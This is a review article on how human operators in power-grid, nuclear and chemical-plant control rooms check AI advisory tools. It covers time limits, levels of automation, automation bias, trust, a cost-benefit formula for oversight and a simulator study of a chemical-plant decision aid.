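# Human oversight of AI recommendations in energy and industrial control rooms: where it helps and where it fails

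## How a control room works and where AI advice enters it

A control room is where a small crew of operators monitors and controls a physical system too large or too dangerous to run from beside the machinery, such as a power grid, a nuclear power station or a chemical plant. The operators have the authority to act on that system. Computers have collected measurements and sounded alarms in control rooms for decades. Advisory tools also recommend an action or a diagnosis, which the operator can accept or reject. Having a trained person make that decision is supposed to make AI safe to use in places where a mistake can black out a city. For this to work, operators have to catch the tool's mistakes and still follow its good advice. How well they can do either depends a good deal on their existing duties and how many minutes they have.

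### The operator's work

Grid operators keep the flow on every line within its limits, fit maintenance outages into the day and prevent blackouts. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes how operators at the French grid company RTE work with dozens of screens, a plan that colleagues drew up the day before, and forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours. The operators are highly trained engineers, and one who moves to an unfamiliar part of the grid can need months of study. Most problems have no set procedure, so an operator thinks of a remedy, tries it in a simulation program, and keeps it or drops it.

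Much of the rest happens by telephone. PJM coordinates the grid in all or part of thirteen US states. Under its manual for transmission operations (PJM, 2026), PJM's operators give instructions to the companies that own the lines, and those companies' operators direct the field crews who do the switching.

Nuclear operators rely much more on written procedures, which guide them through monitoring the plant, assessing its condition, planning a response and carrying it out. A growing number of plants put these procedures on a screen. Choi and Kim (2026), in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors*, describe systems that can show live plant data beside each step, mark completed steps and work out which branch of the procedure applies. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found evidence that the added work of finding information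 and arranging displays draws operators' attention away from the plant and makes them perform their main task less well.

In a chemical plant, automatic controllers make most of the moment-to-moment adjustments. Each keeps a quantity such as pressure, temperature or flow at a target value, called the set point, and the operator steps in when a controller fails or an alarm sounds. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) simulated a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol, and their scenarios give a fair picture of the operator's routine. In one, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. The operator acknowledges the alarm, opens the diagram of the tank section, finds the procedure, switches the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual and adjusts the flow until the pressure recovers. In a harder scenario, the cooling water to a heat exchanger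 fails, and only a field operator, who works out in the plant, can repair it. The control room operator has to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while alarms pile up on the screen, which engineers call an alarm flood. Amazu and colleagues point out that plants seldom automate this kind of recovery because an alarm can have many causes.

### One decision, from measurement to switch

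The standard problem in a grid control room is an overloaded power line. The current heats the line, the metal expands, and if the overload lasts long enough, automatic protection disconnects the line. Its power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. The operator has to move some of the power elsewhere before the line is disconnected.

The process begins when sensors at the substations send readings to a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. Readings can be missing or inconsistent, so a program called a state estimator combines them with a model of the network and calculates the voltage at every point. *Compliance Implementation Guidance Real-time Assessment* (2017), from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes both as ordinary control-room equipment. Neither needs AI, but Marot and colleagues want to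 use it at this step to pick out the few readings that matter now and show them in a single interface, replacing the dozens of screens that the operator has to supervise at once.

Diagnosis comes next, and most of the overloads that operators diagnose have not happened yet. Grid companies follow the N-1 criterion, which means they run their networks so that the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator, leaves everything else within limits. A contingency analysis program checks this by removing elements from a model of the grid one at a time and recalculating the flows. Suppose a line with a limit of 1,000 megavolt-amperes carries 800. The program removes a parallel line, and the flow on the remaining one rises to 1,150. The line is within its limit now, but losing the parallel line would overload it by 150, so the operator has a problem to solve. NERC's standards require such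 an assessment at least every 30 minutes.

Operators already have a way of catching errors in this software. Before PJM's operators pay power stations to change their output, they compare PJM's contingency results with those of the company that owns the line. If the two disagree, they work to the more cautious result until somebody has explained the difference. An AI tool that supplied the diagnosis would need a similar check against a second calculation from a separate model. Some newer tools keep the established programs and put a language model in front of them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes two, X-GridAgent and GridMind, which take a request in plain language and run the power-flow and contingency calculations. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, expect such assistants to shorten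 grid studies considerably, because so much of the work is moving results from one program to the next.

The operator then needs options. PJM's operators begin with measures that cost nothing, such as switching equipment already in place. Next comes redispatch, which means paying some power stations to produce more and others less, then emergency procedures, and finally load shedding, which means cutting off customers. Germany spent €2.9 billion on managing congestion in 2024, according to Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, and some of that money went to redispatch that a different arrangement of switches would have made unnecessary. Finding that arrangement is hard because a large grid has tens of thousands of switching elements, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Operators search by experience and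 test their ideas in simulation. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, report that operators have had little software to help them search.

AI has the most to add at this step. The tool that Westerbeck and colleagues built uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. It tests tens of thousands of switching plans per second with a simplified calculation of the flows, then runs a full calculation on a selection of the best. For each plan it adds up, over all lines, the amount by which the worst single outage would push the flow above the limit. It also counts the switching actions, because every opened switch moves the grid further from the fully connected state that operators know well. The operator receives a varied set of plans that trade congestion relief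 against the amount of switching. The tool does not check short-circuit currents or dynamic stability (whether the grid settles down again after a disturbance), because those calculations take too long. Westerbeck and colleagues leave these safety checks to the operators, so an operator who approved a plan without review would be skipping them.

In nearly all of these designs, the operator makes the choice. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* describes GAIA, another assistant for grid operators, as evaluating safety but leaving final decisions to people. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an early demonstration that responded to an unsafe grid state with several switching plans for the operator to evaluate. The Dutch grid company TenneT has since put a related tool, GridOptions, into its control room. The operator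 carries out the chosen action by conventional means, such as sending a remote command to a circuit breaker or calling a power station or field crew. The contingency analysis then runs again on the changed grid to find the next problem.

### How much time there is

Some control actions happen too fast for a person to intervene. A protection relay, the device that detects a short circuit and orders a breaker to open, works in tens of milliseconds. On many high-voltage lines in PJM's western region, the breaker then closes again automatically after about 28 cycles of the alternating current, a little under half a second, in case the fault was temporary. Nobody could read a recommendation in that time, let alone judge it. Engineers control the relay beforehand by choosing its settings, and operators deal with the result afterwards.

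| Time available | Typical task | Room for human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of milliseconds to half a second | Disconnecting a short circuit, automatic reclosing | None |
| 5 minutes | Flow above a line's highest emergency rating | Enough to approve a prepared action |
| 15 minutes | Flow above a lower rating | Enough for a short check |
| 30 to 45 minutes | Choosing switching plans for forecast congestion | Enough for simulation and discussion |
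| Hours | Starting a power station | Ample |
| Weeks to months | Scheduling maintenance outages | Ample, with several reviewers |

PJM's deadlines fall in the middle of this range. Each line has a normal rating and several higher emergency ratings that it can bear for a limited time. When the actual flow exceeds the highest rating, called the load-dump rating, operators have 5 minutes to reduce it, by cutting off customers if nothing else works. When the flow exceeds one of the lower ratings, they usually have 15 minutes. They have 30 minutes to deal with an overload that appears only in the contingency analysis, because the outage that would cause it has not occurred.

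These figures overstate the time operators have to think. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. In a hypothetical case, a flow must come down within 15 minutes and the power station that can relieve it needs 8 minutes to respond, so the operator has 7 minutes to decide. If a tool takes 5 of those minutes to compute its advice, the operator has 2 left to check it. The operator is formally free to refuse the advice, but has hardly any time to find out whether refusal is warranted.

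Westerbeck and colleagues designed their tool to leave operators time to review its advice. It addresses congestion that grid companies forecast a day or some hours ahead. German operators take about 45 minutes to find a switching plan by hand, and Belgian operators aim for less than 30. The tool therefore had to finish within 15 minutes, which leaves about 30 minutes in Germany and 15 in Belgium to review the plans and run the studies the tool leaves out. Operational planners at two European grid companies are now evaluating it. Planning is a good place to introduce advisory tools because a reviewer who doubts the tool's plans can still find one by hand.

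### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

Human in the loop means nothing happens until a person approves it. Human on the loop means the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under full automation, the system acts and nobody can intervene, as with the relay.

These terms describe only the last part of a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent, and the degree of automation is the machine's share across all four. The tool for switching plans does nearly all of the analysis, much of the deciding and none of the acting, so it is highly automated even though a human is still in the loop. This is typical of advisory tools,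 and it means a person must approve the result of an analysis they did not carry out.

*Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) sets out five levels of automation for nuclear plants: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. Choi and Kim adapted the scale to on-screen procedures and expanded it to six levels. At their third level, the software recommends which branch of a procedure to follow, and the operator carries out every action by hand. At the fourth, the operator presses an "Execute" button and the software acts. Both count as human in the loop, but Choi and Kim see the most important change between these two levels, because the operator goes from controlling the plant to approving the software's actions. Working through the steps by hand gives the operator several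 more chances to notice a problem. At the fifth level, the software announces an action and performs it unless the operator objects within a set time.

O'Hara and colleagues define "operation by exception" differently from Choi and Kim. In their version, the machine runs everything until it meets particular circumstances, and then an operator must approve the critical decisions. An inattentive operator therefore holds up the action, whereas in Choi and Kim's version an inattentive operator lets it through. Anyone comparing studies of "operation by exception" needs to know which version the participants faced.

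A grid control room can switch between these arrangements within one piece of software. Some line owners send PJM line limits that vary with the local weather. Normally PJM's computers run validation checks on each new set of limits and apply it if it passes, which leaves the operator on the loop. An operator with doubts can switch to a manual mode in which a person must review and approve every new set, which puts the operator in the loop. Because the operator chooses the mode, the operator must first notice a reason to switch.

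O'Hara and colleagues argue that people should generally be in charge of automation and able to stop it, except for actions that people cannot perform reliably in the time available, such as a reactor scram (emergency shutdown). Choi and Kim suggest more automation for long routine procedures, where attention fades, and less for emergencies, where the operator's authority matters most. Their argument depends on operators having more time than emergencies usually allow. One of the small reactor designs they studied removes its own heat for 72 hours without human action. Their advice does not apply to a grid operator with a line above its load-dump rating, who has 5 minutes to act.

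### Errors, reliance and how researchers measure them

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output, or the absence of it, instead of checking for oneself. The EU AI Act mentions it by name. It produces commission errors, such as opening a breaker because the tool wrongly recommended it, and omission errors, such as missing a failing pump because no alarm came up. Researchers provoke commission errors with wrong-advice trials, in which they set the tool to give bad advice, and omission errors by introducing a fault that the tool does not flag. Both methods need a comparison group that works without the tool, because some faults are hard for anyone to spot, and a person who checked carefully and still got it wrong was not biased.

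Over-reliance means accepting advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring or overriding it when it is right. Both terms describe what the operator did, without explaining why. Measuring them requires the share of bad advice that operators accept and the share of good advice that they reject. An overall acceptance rate doesn't show either. If a tool gives 100 recommendations, 90 of them good, an operator who accepts only the 90 good ones has the same 90 percent acceptance rate as one who accepts 80 good ones and all 10 bad ones. Companies that use a tool daily can easily log acceptance, but to measure over-reliance they also need to know which recommendations were bad, and often nobody finds out.

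Situation awareness means knowing the state of the plant or grid, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. An operator might see that a tank's pressure is falling, understand that the nitrogen supply has failed, and expect air to enter the tank if nothing changes. Many studies measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people rate their own experience after the task. The usual score is understanding minus the difference between demand (how much attention the situation required) and supply (how much attention the person had to give). SART is quick and does not disturb the work, but people cannot report what they failed to notice, so a confident operator who misunderstands the plant's state can score well.

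In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), a researcher asks the operator timed questions during the task. The researcher first signals that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when ready. The researcher then asks something like "Is the pressure in the tank rising or falling?" while all the displays remain visible. A fast, correct answer suggests that the operator already knew it or knew exactly where to look. The delay before accepting the question roughly indicates how busy the operator was. The drawback is that the question interrupts the operator and may prompt them to check a display they would otherwise have ignored.

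Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. In the standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original version, they also compare the six in pairs to show which mattered most, and those choices weight the average. Many researchers skip this step and use the unweighted mean. Others record heart rate, eye movements or brain activity, so the operator doesn't have to fill in a form but does have to wear equipment. Amazu and colleagues consider such devices too intrusive for daily operation and instead use the plant's own records of how quickly the operator switched a valve to manual, how many diagrams and procedures they opened, and which alarms they acknowledged or silenced. Such logs can also show whether an operator looked at any independent information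 before accepting a recommendation, which neither a workload score nor a self-rating can establish.

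## What theory predicts about a person who checks a machine's advice

An operator who reviews a tool's advice can stop a wrong recommendation but can also stop a right one, and every review takes time. Psychologists were studying people in this position decades before control rooms had AI, and many of their conclusions are discouraging.

### Why checking should help

Operators know things that never reach the tool. A field crew may have just phoned to say a breaker is sticking, or the operator may remember that a certain gauge reads low in cold weather. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines, quotes a boiler operator who used to judge the fire by its colour and the boiler by its sound. Computer control had taken the operator away from these cues, and a tool that works only from sensor data doesn't have them either. *The ironies of human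 factors* (2025) argues more broadly that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability and try to control it with training, procedures and automation, yet few of those remedies would work without that variation.

Checking can help even when the operator has no more information than the tool, provided the two make mistakes on different cases. If a tool is wrong 5 percent of the time and the operator misses 40 percent of its errors, 2 percent of the advice is both wrong and carried out. The operator does not have to be better than the tool. An operator who would have come up with a worse switching plan can still see that the tool's plan relies on a line that a crew is about to take out of service.

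It is less clear how often this works in practice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis of many experiments, by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but they often did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would have done alone. When the AI was the better of the two, human involvement in those cases made the result worse.

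### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) presents the classic argument for expecting problems when people supervise automation. It mainly concerns process plants where automatic controls ran the process and an operator stood by to take over. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks they do not know how to automate.

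The operator also gets worse at those tasks. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may work like a beginner, and has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Diagnosis suffers too, because people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

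Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A grid operator who has 7 minutes to judge a redispatch must already have that picture.

With an advisory tool, an operator who carries out the approved actions by hand keeps practising the switching, but not the search for a remedy. Operators need that second skill to recognise a poor recommendation and to manage when the tool is down. Bainbridge wrote that people following a computer's advice get no practice in using their own intelligence, and that they react more slowly than if they had worked out the steps themselves. A later meta-analysis of experiments found that people cope worse with failures as the degree of automation rises. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful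 automation may need the most spending on operator training, because it gives operators the least practice.

Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that people can effectively watch a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Plants therefore need alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. She added that making operators keep a log is no safeguard, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

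Bainbridge's most radical objection is that a person who must check a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". Engineers give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more factors more quickly than a person can. The operator therefore cannot retrace the decision in the time available, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if human judgement was too weak to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should be strong enough to overrule the computer.

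For some advisory tools, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Nobody could follow the search that Westerbeck and colleagues' tool runs, but an operator can put one of the resulting plans into an ordinary power-flow program and see whether it overloads a line. Diagnoses are harder to check. If a tool names a leaking valve as the cause of forty alarms, the operator has to trace the cause again or send somebody to look.

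Checking a machine's advice adds work even when the check is feasible. Bainbridge described a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

### Misuse, disuse and trust

Some operators reject automation that works. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called this kind of under-reliance "disuse" and called over-reliance "misuse". They used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for how well people will then perform, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. They argued that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

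False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers have not allowed for how rare the real event is. Suppose a monitor catches 99 percent of pump faults and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of checks on healthy pumps. If 1 check in 1,000 involves a real fault, then 100,000 checks produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about ten in eleven alarms are false even though the monitor is very accurate. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system mostly gives false alarms. People learn to ignore such alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods in which a person with an alarm could outperform the person alone only when the false alarm rate was fairly low.

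Lee and See treat trust as central to the problem and define it as the attitude that something will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, and it doesn't always match their trust. An operator may trust a tool but not use it because there is no time to start it up. Conversely, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, write that people short of time or mental capacity can accept a model's output unchecked even if they are not inclined to trust it.

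Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the tool can do. Lee and See also want trust to change noticeably when the tool's capability changes, which they call resolution, and to be specific to a function and a moment. An operator with specific trust in the switching tool would believe the line flows it calculates, but would not assume that a plan is safe for short-circuit currents, which it does not calculate. The operator would also be warier of the tool on a day when several sensors are out of service.

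Knowing how often a tool is right on average does not, by itself, let an operator catch its errors. An operator who knows only that the tool is right 95 percent of the time has no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another, and would usually do best to accept them all. To catch the wrong 5 percent, the operator has to know which recommendations to doubt.

Trust and reliance also reinforce each other. Operators who distrust a system tend not to use it, so they never see it perform well. Operators who trust it monitor it less, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. According to Lee and See, a small difference in initial trust can therefore lead two operators to opposite extremes. Advisory tools reduce this problem because operators still see the advice they ignore, but only partly, because they can't see what a rejected switching plan would have done.

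How much trust people lose in a tool depends on more than its error rate. In experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a small unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Estimates of the reliability below which trust drops sharply ranged from 60 to 90 percent.

### Where the operator's attention goes

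Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain missed errors by how people divide their attention. They argue that complacency appears when a person has several things to do at once and shifts attention from the automated task, which seems to need it least, to the others. The habit grows stronger as long as nothing goes wrong. Both experts and novices are prone to complacency, and simple practice does not overcome it.

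The experiments that Lee and See reviewed fit this account. People who had to monitor highly reliable automation alongside other tasks, including experienced pilots, were poor at detecting its failures. People whose only task was to monitor it detected almost all of them. That result is hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, which implies that people with nothing else to do should miss many failures. Both problems could still occur in the same control room, with attention lapsing on a quiet night and other tasks interfering with monitoring during an alarm flood.

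Complacency also seems to depend more on the situation than on character. In one experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to be complacent detected 53 percent of automation failures, while those who scored low detected 19 percent.

In Parasuraman and Manzey's account of automation bias, some people never look at the readings that would contradict the advice, and others look but fail to take in what the readings mean. Placing the raw data beside the recommendation may help operators who would not have searched for it, but it does much less for those who look without taking it in. A log showing that an operator opened a diagram therefore does not prove that the operator checked anything.

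### When oversight pays

Whether a review is worth having depends on how these gains and losses add up. The comparison is between a tool whose advice takes effect automatically and the same tool with an operator who reviews each recommendation first. Six quantities matter:

- *a* is the share of advice that is right.
- *d* is the share of wrong advice that the operator catches and corrects.
- *f* is the share of right advice that the operator needlessly overrides.
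- *L* is the average loss avoided per catch.
- *C* is the average cost of a needless override.
- *K* is the cost of checking one recommendation.

A recommendation is wrong with probability 1 − a. The operator then catches it with probability d and saves L, so the average gain per recommendation is (1 − a)·d·L. It is right with probability a, and the operator then overrides it with probability f at a cost of C, so the average loss is a·f·C. The check costs K in either case. Oversight therefore pays when

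(1 − a)·d·L > a·f·C + K

Suppose an operator checks 1,000 recommendations from a tool that is right 95 percent of the time. The operator catches 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations (d = 0.6) and overrides 38 of the 950 right ones (f = 0.04). If checking itself causes no loss, oversight breaks even when the benefit of a catch is 38/30, or about 1.27, times the loss from a needless override. If each check causes a hundredth of that loss, the 1,000 checks add the equivalent of 10 more overrides, and the ratio rises to 1.6.

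If the tool improves until it is right 99.5 percent of the time and the operator stays the same, 1,000 recommendations will include 5 errors. The operator will catch 3 of them and needlessly override about 40 correct recommendations. Even if checking takes no time or effort, the benefit of catching an error must now be about 13 times the harm of a needless override for checking to be worthwhile.

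A ratio of 13 may be easy to reach in a control room, because a blackout costs vastly more than a needless override, which might mean paying for redispatch that a switching plan would have avoided. But most wrong advice does not cause a blackout, so the average loss avoided may be modest. For example, a plan that would overload a line after a particular outage does no harm unless that outage happens.

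The benefit of checking also depends on which errors the operator catches. Suppose that 48 of the 50 errors each do as much harm as one needless override, and the other 2 each do 500 times as much. An operator with a d of 0.6 who catches 30 of the small errors prevents 30 units of harm but adds 38 through needless overrides. Another operator with the same d who catches 28 small errors and both large ones prevents 1,028 units.

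### What happens as errors become rare

An operator's objection is a kind of alarm, and as with the pump monitor, a larger share of alarms are false when real errors are rarer. With the 95 percent tool, 30 of the operator's 68 interventions are justified, or 44 percent. With the 99.5 percent tool, the figure is 7 percent. Managers who see that record may start to discourage overrides, including the few that are justified.

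The calculation holds d constant at 0.6, but there are good reasons to expect it to fall. An operator who sees one error in 200 recommendations gets little practice in recognising errors, and becomes less attentive after a long run of good advice.

But d can also fall because the operator is behaving sensibly. In signal detection theory, which Peh and colleagues use to model checking tasks, each recommendation arouses some suspicion in the operator, on average more when it is wrong, and the operator objects when the suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong advice, as the theory normally assumes, an operator with d = 0.6 and f = 0.04 who raises the threshold until f is 0.01 will have a d of about 0.37. This operator catches fewer errors but overrides far less good advice, which suits a tool that is seldom wrong. Lee and See mention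 a related argument by Moray, that people who look less often at a reliable system may be striking the best balance between the time and effort of looking and the chance of a failure.

Complacency has a different effect. An operator who gathers less evidence becomes worse at telling right advice from wrong, wherever the threshold lies.

| Situation | a | d | f | Errors caught per 1,000 | Good advice lost per 1,000 | Break-even value of a catch, in needless overrides (K = 0) |
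|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 30 | 38 | 1.27 |
| Better tool, same operator | 0.995 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 3 | 39.8 | 13.3 |
| Better tool, operator slower to object | 0.995 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Better tool, operator checks less carefully | 0.995 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 39.8 | 26.5 |

In the extreme case, an operator who looks at nothing and objects at random has equal d and f. With the better tool, a catch would then have to be worth 199 needless overrides. A fall in d is therefore ambiguous without a measurement of f.

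### When the person and the tool read the same faulty sensor

A second judgement adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the first. Suppose a pressure transmitter sticks at a normal value while the pressure in a tank rises. The tool reads the transmitter and recommends no action. A conscientious operator looks at the pressure display, which takes its value from the same transmitter, and agrees. The operator may feel more confident after this check, although it could not have revealed the fault.

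If 20 of the 50 errors in the first example came from readings like this, the operator would miss all 20 and catch 18 of the other 30 (60 percent). The overall d would drop from 0.6 to 0.36, and a catch would have to be worth 2.1 needless overrides instead of 1.27. Bad readings can also raise f. If a state estimator has already discarded a faulty measurement, the tool's advice may be sound, but an operator who still sees the raw value may override it.

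A correct reading can still mislead an operator. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it. If a tank has a small leak, the controller may let in more gas to keep the pressure at its set point. An operator who watches only the pressure then sees nothing wrong until the controller can no longer keep up.

Models, like sensors, can be a shared source of error. An operator who tests a switching plan in a simulation that uses the tool's own network model will not find mistakes in that model, such as a line wrongly shown as in service. PJM compares its contingency results with those of the line's owner, which gives better protection as long as the two models do not draw on the same bad data. Bainbridge cited a proposal to wire the displays for the main process values directly to the plant and use computer displays only for detail. A phone call to a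 field operator standing beside the tank also provides independent evidence, which would have been valuable in several accidents where signals were missing or misleading.

### Applying the formula

One objection to treating d and f as constants is that they depend on the operator's training, the display and the time available. Lee and See describe a study in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. In another study, a navigation aid's errors reduced reliance more among drivers who knew the city, and so were more confident in themselves, than among drivers who did not.

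The effect of time pressure is hard to predict. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI advice. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The experts did better overall with the AI, but about 7 percent of the time wrong advice overturned a judgement that had been correct. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the advice, and the resulting errors were larger. Pressure can therefore make a missed error more harmful even when it does not change d. Bainbridge, however, quoted an older observation that people under heavy load stepped in and overrode the computer much more often. More experienced pathologists in the 2026 study relied less on the AI, which should help them resist bad advice but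 could also lead them to reject more good advice.

None of this invalidates the inequality, which is only bookkeeping, but its values have to come from the situation in question. A grid company, for example, would need separate figures for day-ahead planning and a 5-minute emergency, and could not use a hospital's figures for either.

Getting those figures is laborious. To estimate a and f, someone has to judge afterwards whether each recommendation was right, including those the operator accepted. To estimate a d of 0.6 to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 92 wrong recommendations, and a tool that is right 99.5 percent of the time would have to issue more than 18,000 recommendations to produce that many. Wrong-advice trials are much quicker, but an operator who meets bad advice once in five recommendations will be more alert than one who meets it once in 200, so the trials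 probably overstate d in daily use. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it, in which case f would be too high as well.

K includes the operator's time, any delay to the remedy, and whatever the operator neglected while checking. Estimating L and C requires simulating what would have happened otherwise. The simulation must include the action the operator took instead of following the advice, because an operator who rejects a bad recommendation but does something equally bad avoids no loss.

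## Simulator and laboratory experiments with students and other non-operators

Licensed operators are few and hard to release from their shifts, so researchers often test advisory tools on students instead. They can measure a tool's effect by presenting the same faults to one group with the tool and another without it. If the tool is always right, the experiment shows how quickly people act on good advice and how often they ignore it. To find out whether people would catch bad advice, researchers need to include trials in which the tool is wrong, and fewer have done so.

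### An advisory tool in a simulated chemical plant

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested an AI tool in the simulated formaldehyde plant described earlier. Their 48 volunteers were mostly students, the majority of them taking a master's degree in chemical engineering. All the volunteers had the same alarms and on-screen procedures, and 25 of them also had a box on the screen that showed the tool's advice. The other 23 worked without the tool.

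These were two of the four groups in a larger test campaign. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the shared dataset of 92 people, whose average age was 25. Several papers analyse this dataset, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The papers also differ slightly on how many people used the tool.

Participants in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) had only brief training, a five-minute video followed by 30 to 45 minutes of instruction. They all went through the three fault scenarios in the same order, from easiest to hardest, so the results of the last scenario also reflect practice and tiredness.

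### How the tool arrives at its advice

The core of the tool is an influence diagram, a network that links measurements with possible faults, actions and accidents. Probabilities describe how each affects the others. Mietkiewicz and colleagues derived many of these probabilities from physics. For example, the pressure in the tank follows from the mass of gas and the space it fills.

To detect a fault, the tool tests whether the readings fit together:

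conflict = log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … / P(e₁, e₂, …)]

The top of the fraction is the product of the separate readings' probabilities, and the bottom is the probability of seeing them all at once. If the fraction's logarithm is positive, the readings appear together less often than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose the automatic nitrogen control is on 90 percent of the time, the nitrogen flow is low 10 percent of the time, and the two coincide 1 percent of the time. The fraction is 0.09/0.01, or 9, and its logarithm is positive, which indicates that something is wrong.

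The tool then searches for a fault that would explain the conflict. If a control valve failure has a probability of 1 percent, and all three occur together 0.9 percent of the time, the fraction becomes 0.0009/0.009, or 0.1. The logarithm is now negative, so the tool diagnoses a valve failure.

For each available action *a*, it next calculates the expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | readings)

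Here *h* is a possible outcome and U is its value, with accidents counted as costs. Mietkiewicz and colleagues set the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. If the chance of an explosion were 10 percent with no action and 1 percent with a valve adjustment, the expected losses would be $100,000 and $10,000, and the tool would recommend adjusting the valve. It makes this calculation for each of the next ten minutes.

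The diagram works with ranges instead of exact numbers, so it might advise setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour. A second program, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to keep the process close to its set point, then proposes an exact value such as 5.6. The tool shows the participant this value only if it lies inside the diagram's range, and otherwise shows the range alone. This blocks extreme values from the second program, but doesn't help if the diagram has misdiagnosed the fault, because the range would then be wrong as well.

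### Three faults, and almost no wrong advice

In the first scenario, the tank's automatic pressure control fails, and the tool advises switching the nitrogen valve to manual and setting the flow to 5.6.

The second scenario looks the same at first, but the main nitrogen supply has failed. The tool initially attributes the problem to the control valve. When it re-evaluates the readings ten seconds later, the conflict is still there, so it changes its diagnosis and recommends the backup supply. The backup takes two minutes to start, and the participant has to reduce the pump power in the meantime to slow the tank's pressure loss.

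The third is the cooling-water failure that only a field operator can repair. The tool first recommends manual control and a new set point, which doesn't work. It then advises calling the supervisor, who sends the field operator. During the repair, the tool suggests a cooling temperature for the reactor.

The tool therefore gave a mistaken diagnosis in the second scenario and an ineffective remedy in the third, but it soon corrected itself both times. None of the papers describes a trial in which the advice stayed wrong. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) treated the tool's control values as "ideally optimal" and counted any departure from them as the participant's error. The campaign provides some evidence about under-reliance, but no estimate of the share of wrong advice that people catch. The formula for when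 oversight is worthwhile requires that estimate.

### Faster action, but no clear drop in failures

Participants with the tool acted much sooner in the first two scenarios. Reaction time was the time from the start of the fault until the participant switched the relevant control to manual. In the table, "significant" means that a difference this large would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the tool had no effect.

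| Scenario | Measure | Without tool (seconds) | With tool (seconds) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaction time | 276 | 107 | Yes |
| 1 | Time to correct valve setting | 339 | 259 | No |
| 2 | Reaction time | 267 | 63 | Yes |
| 2 | Time to switch to backup | 361 | 155 | Yes |
| 3 | Reaction time | 190 | 117 | No |
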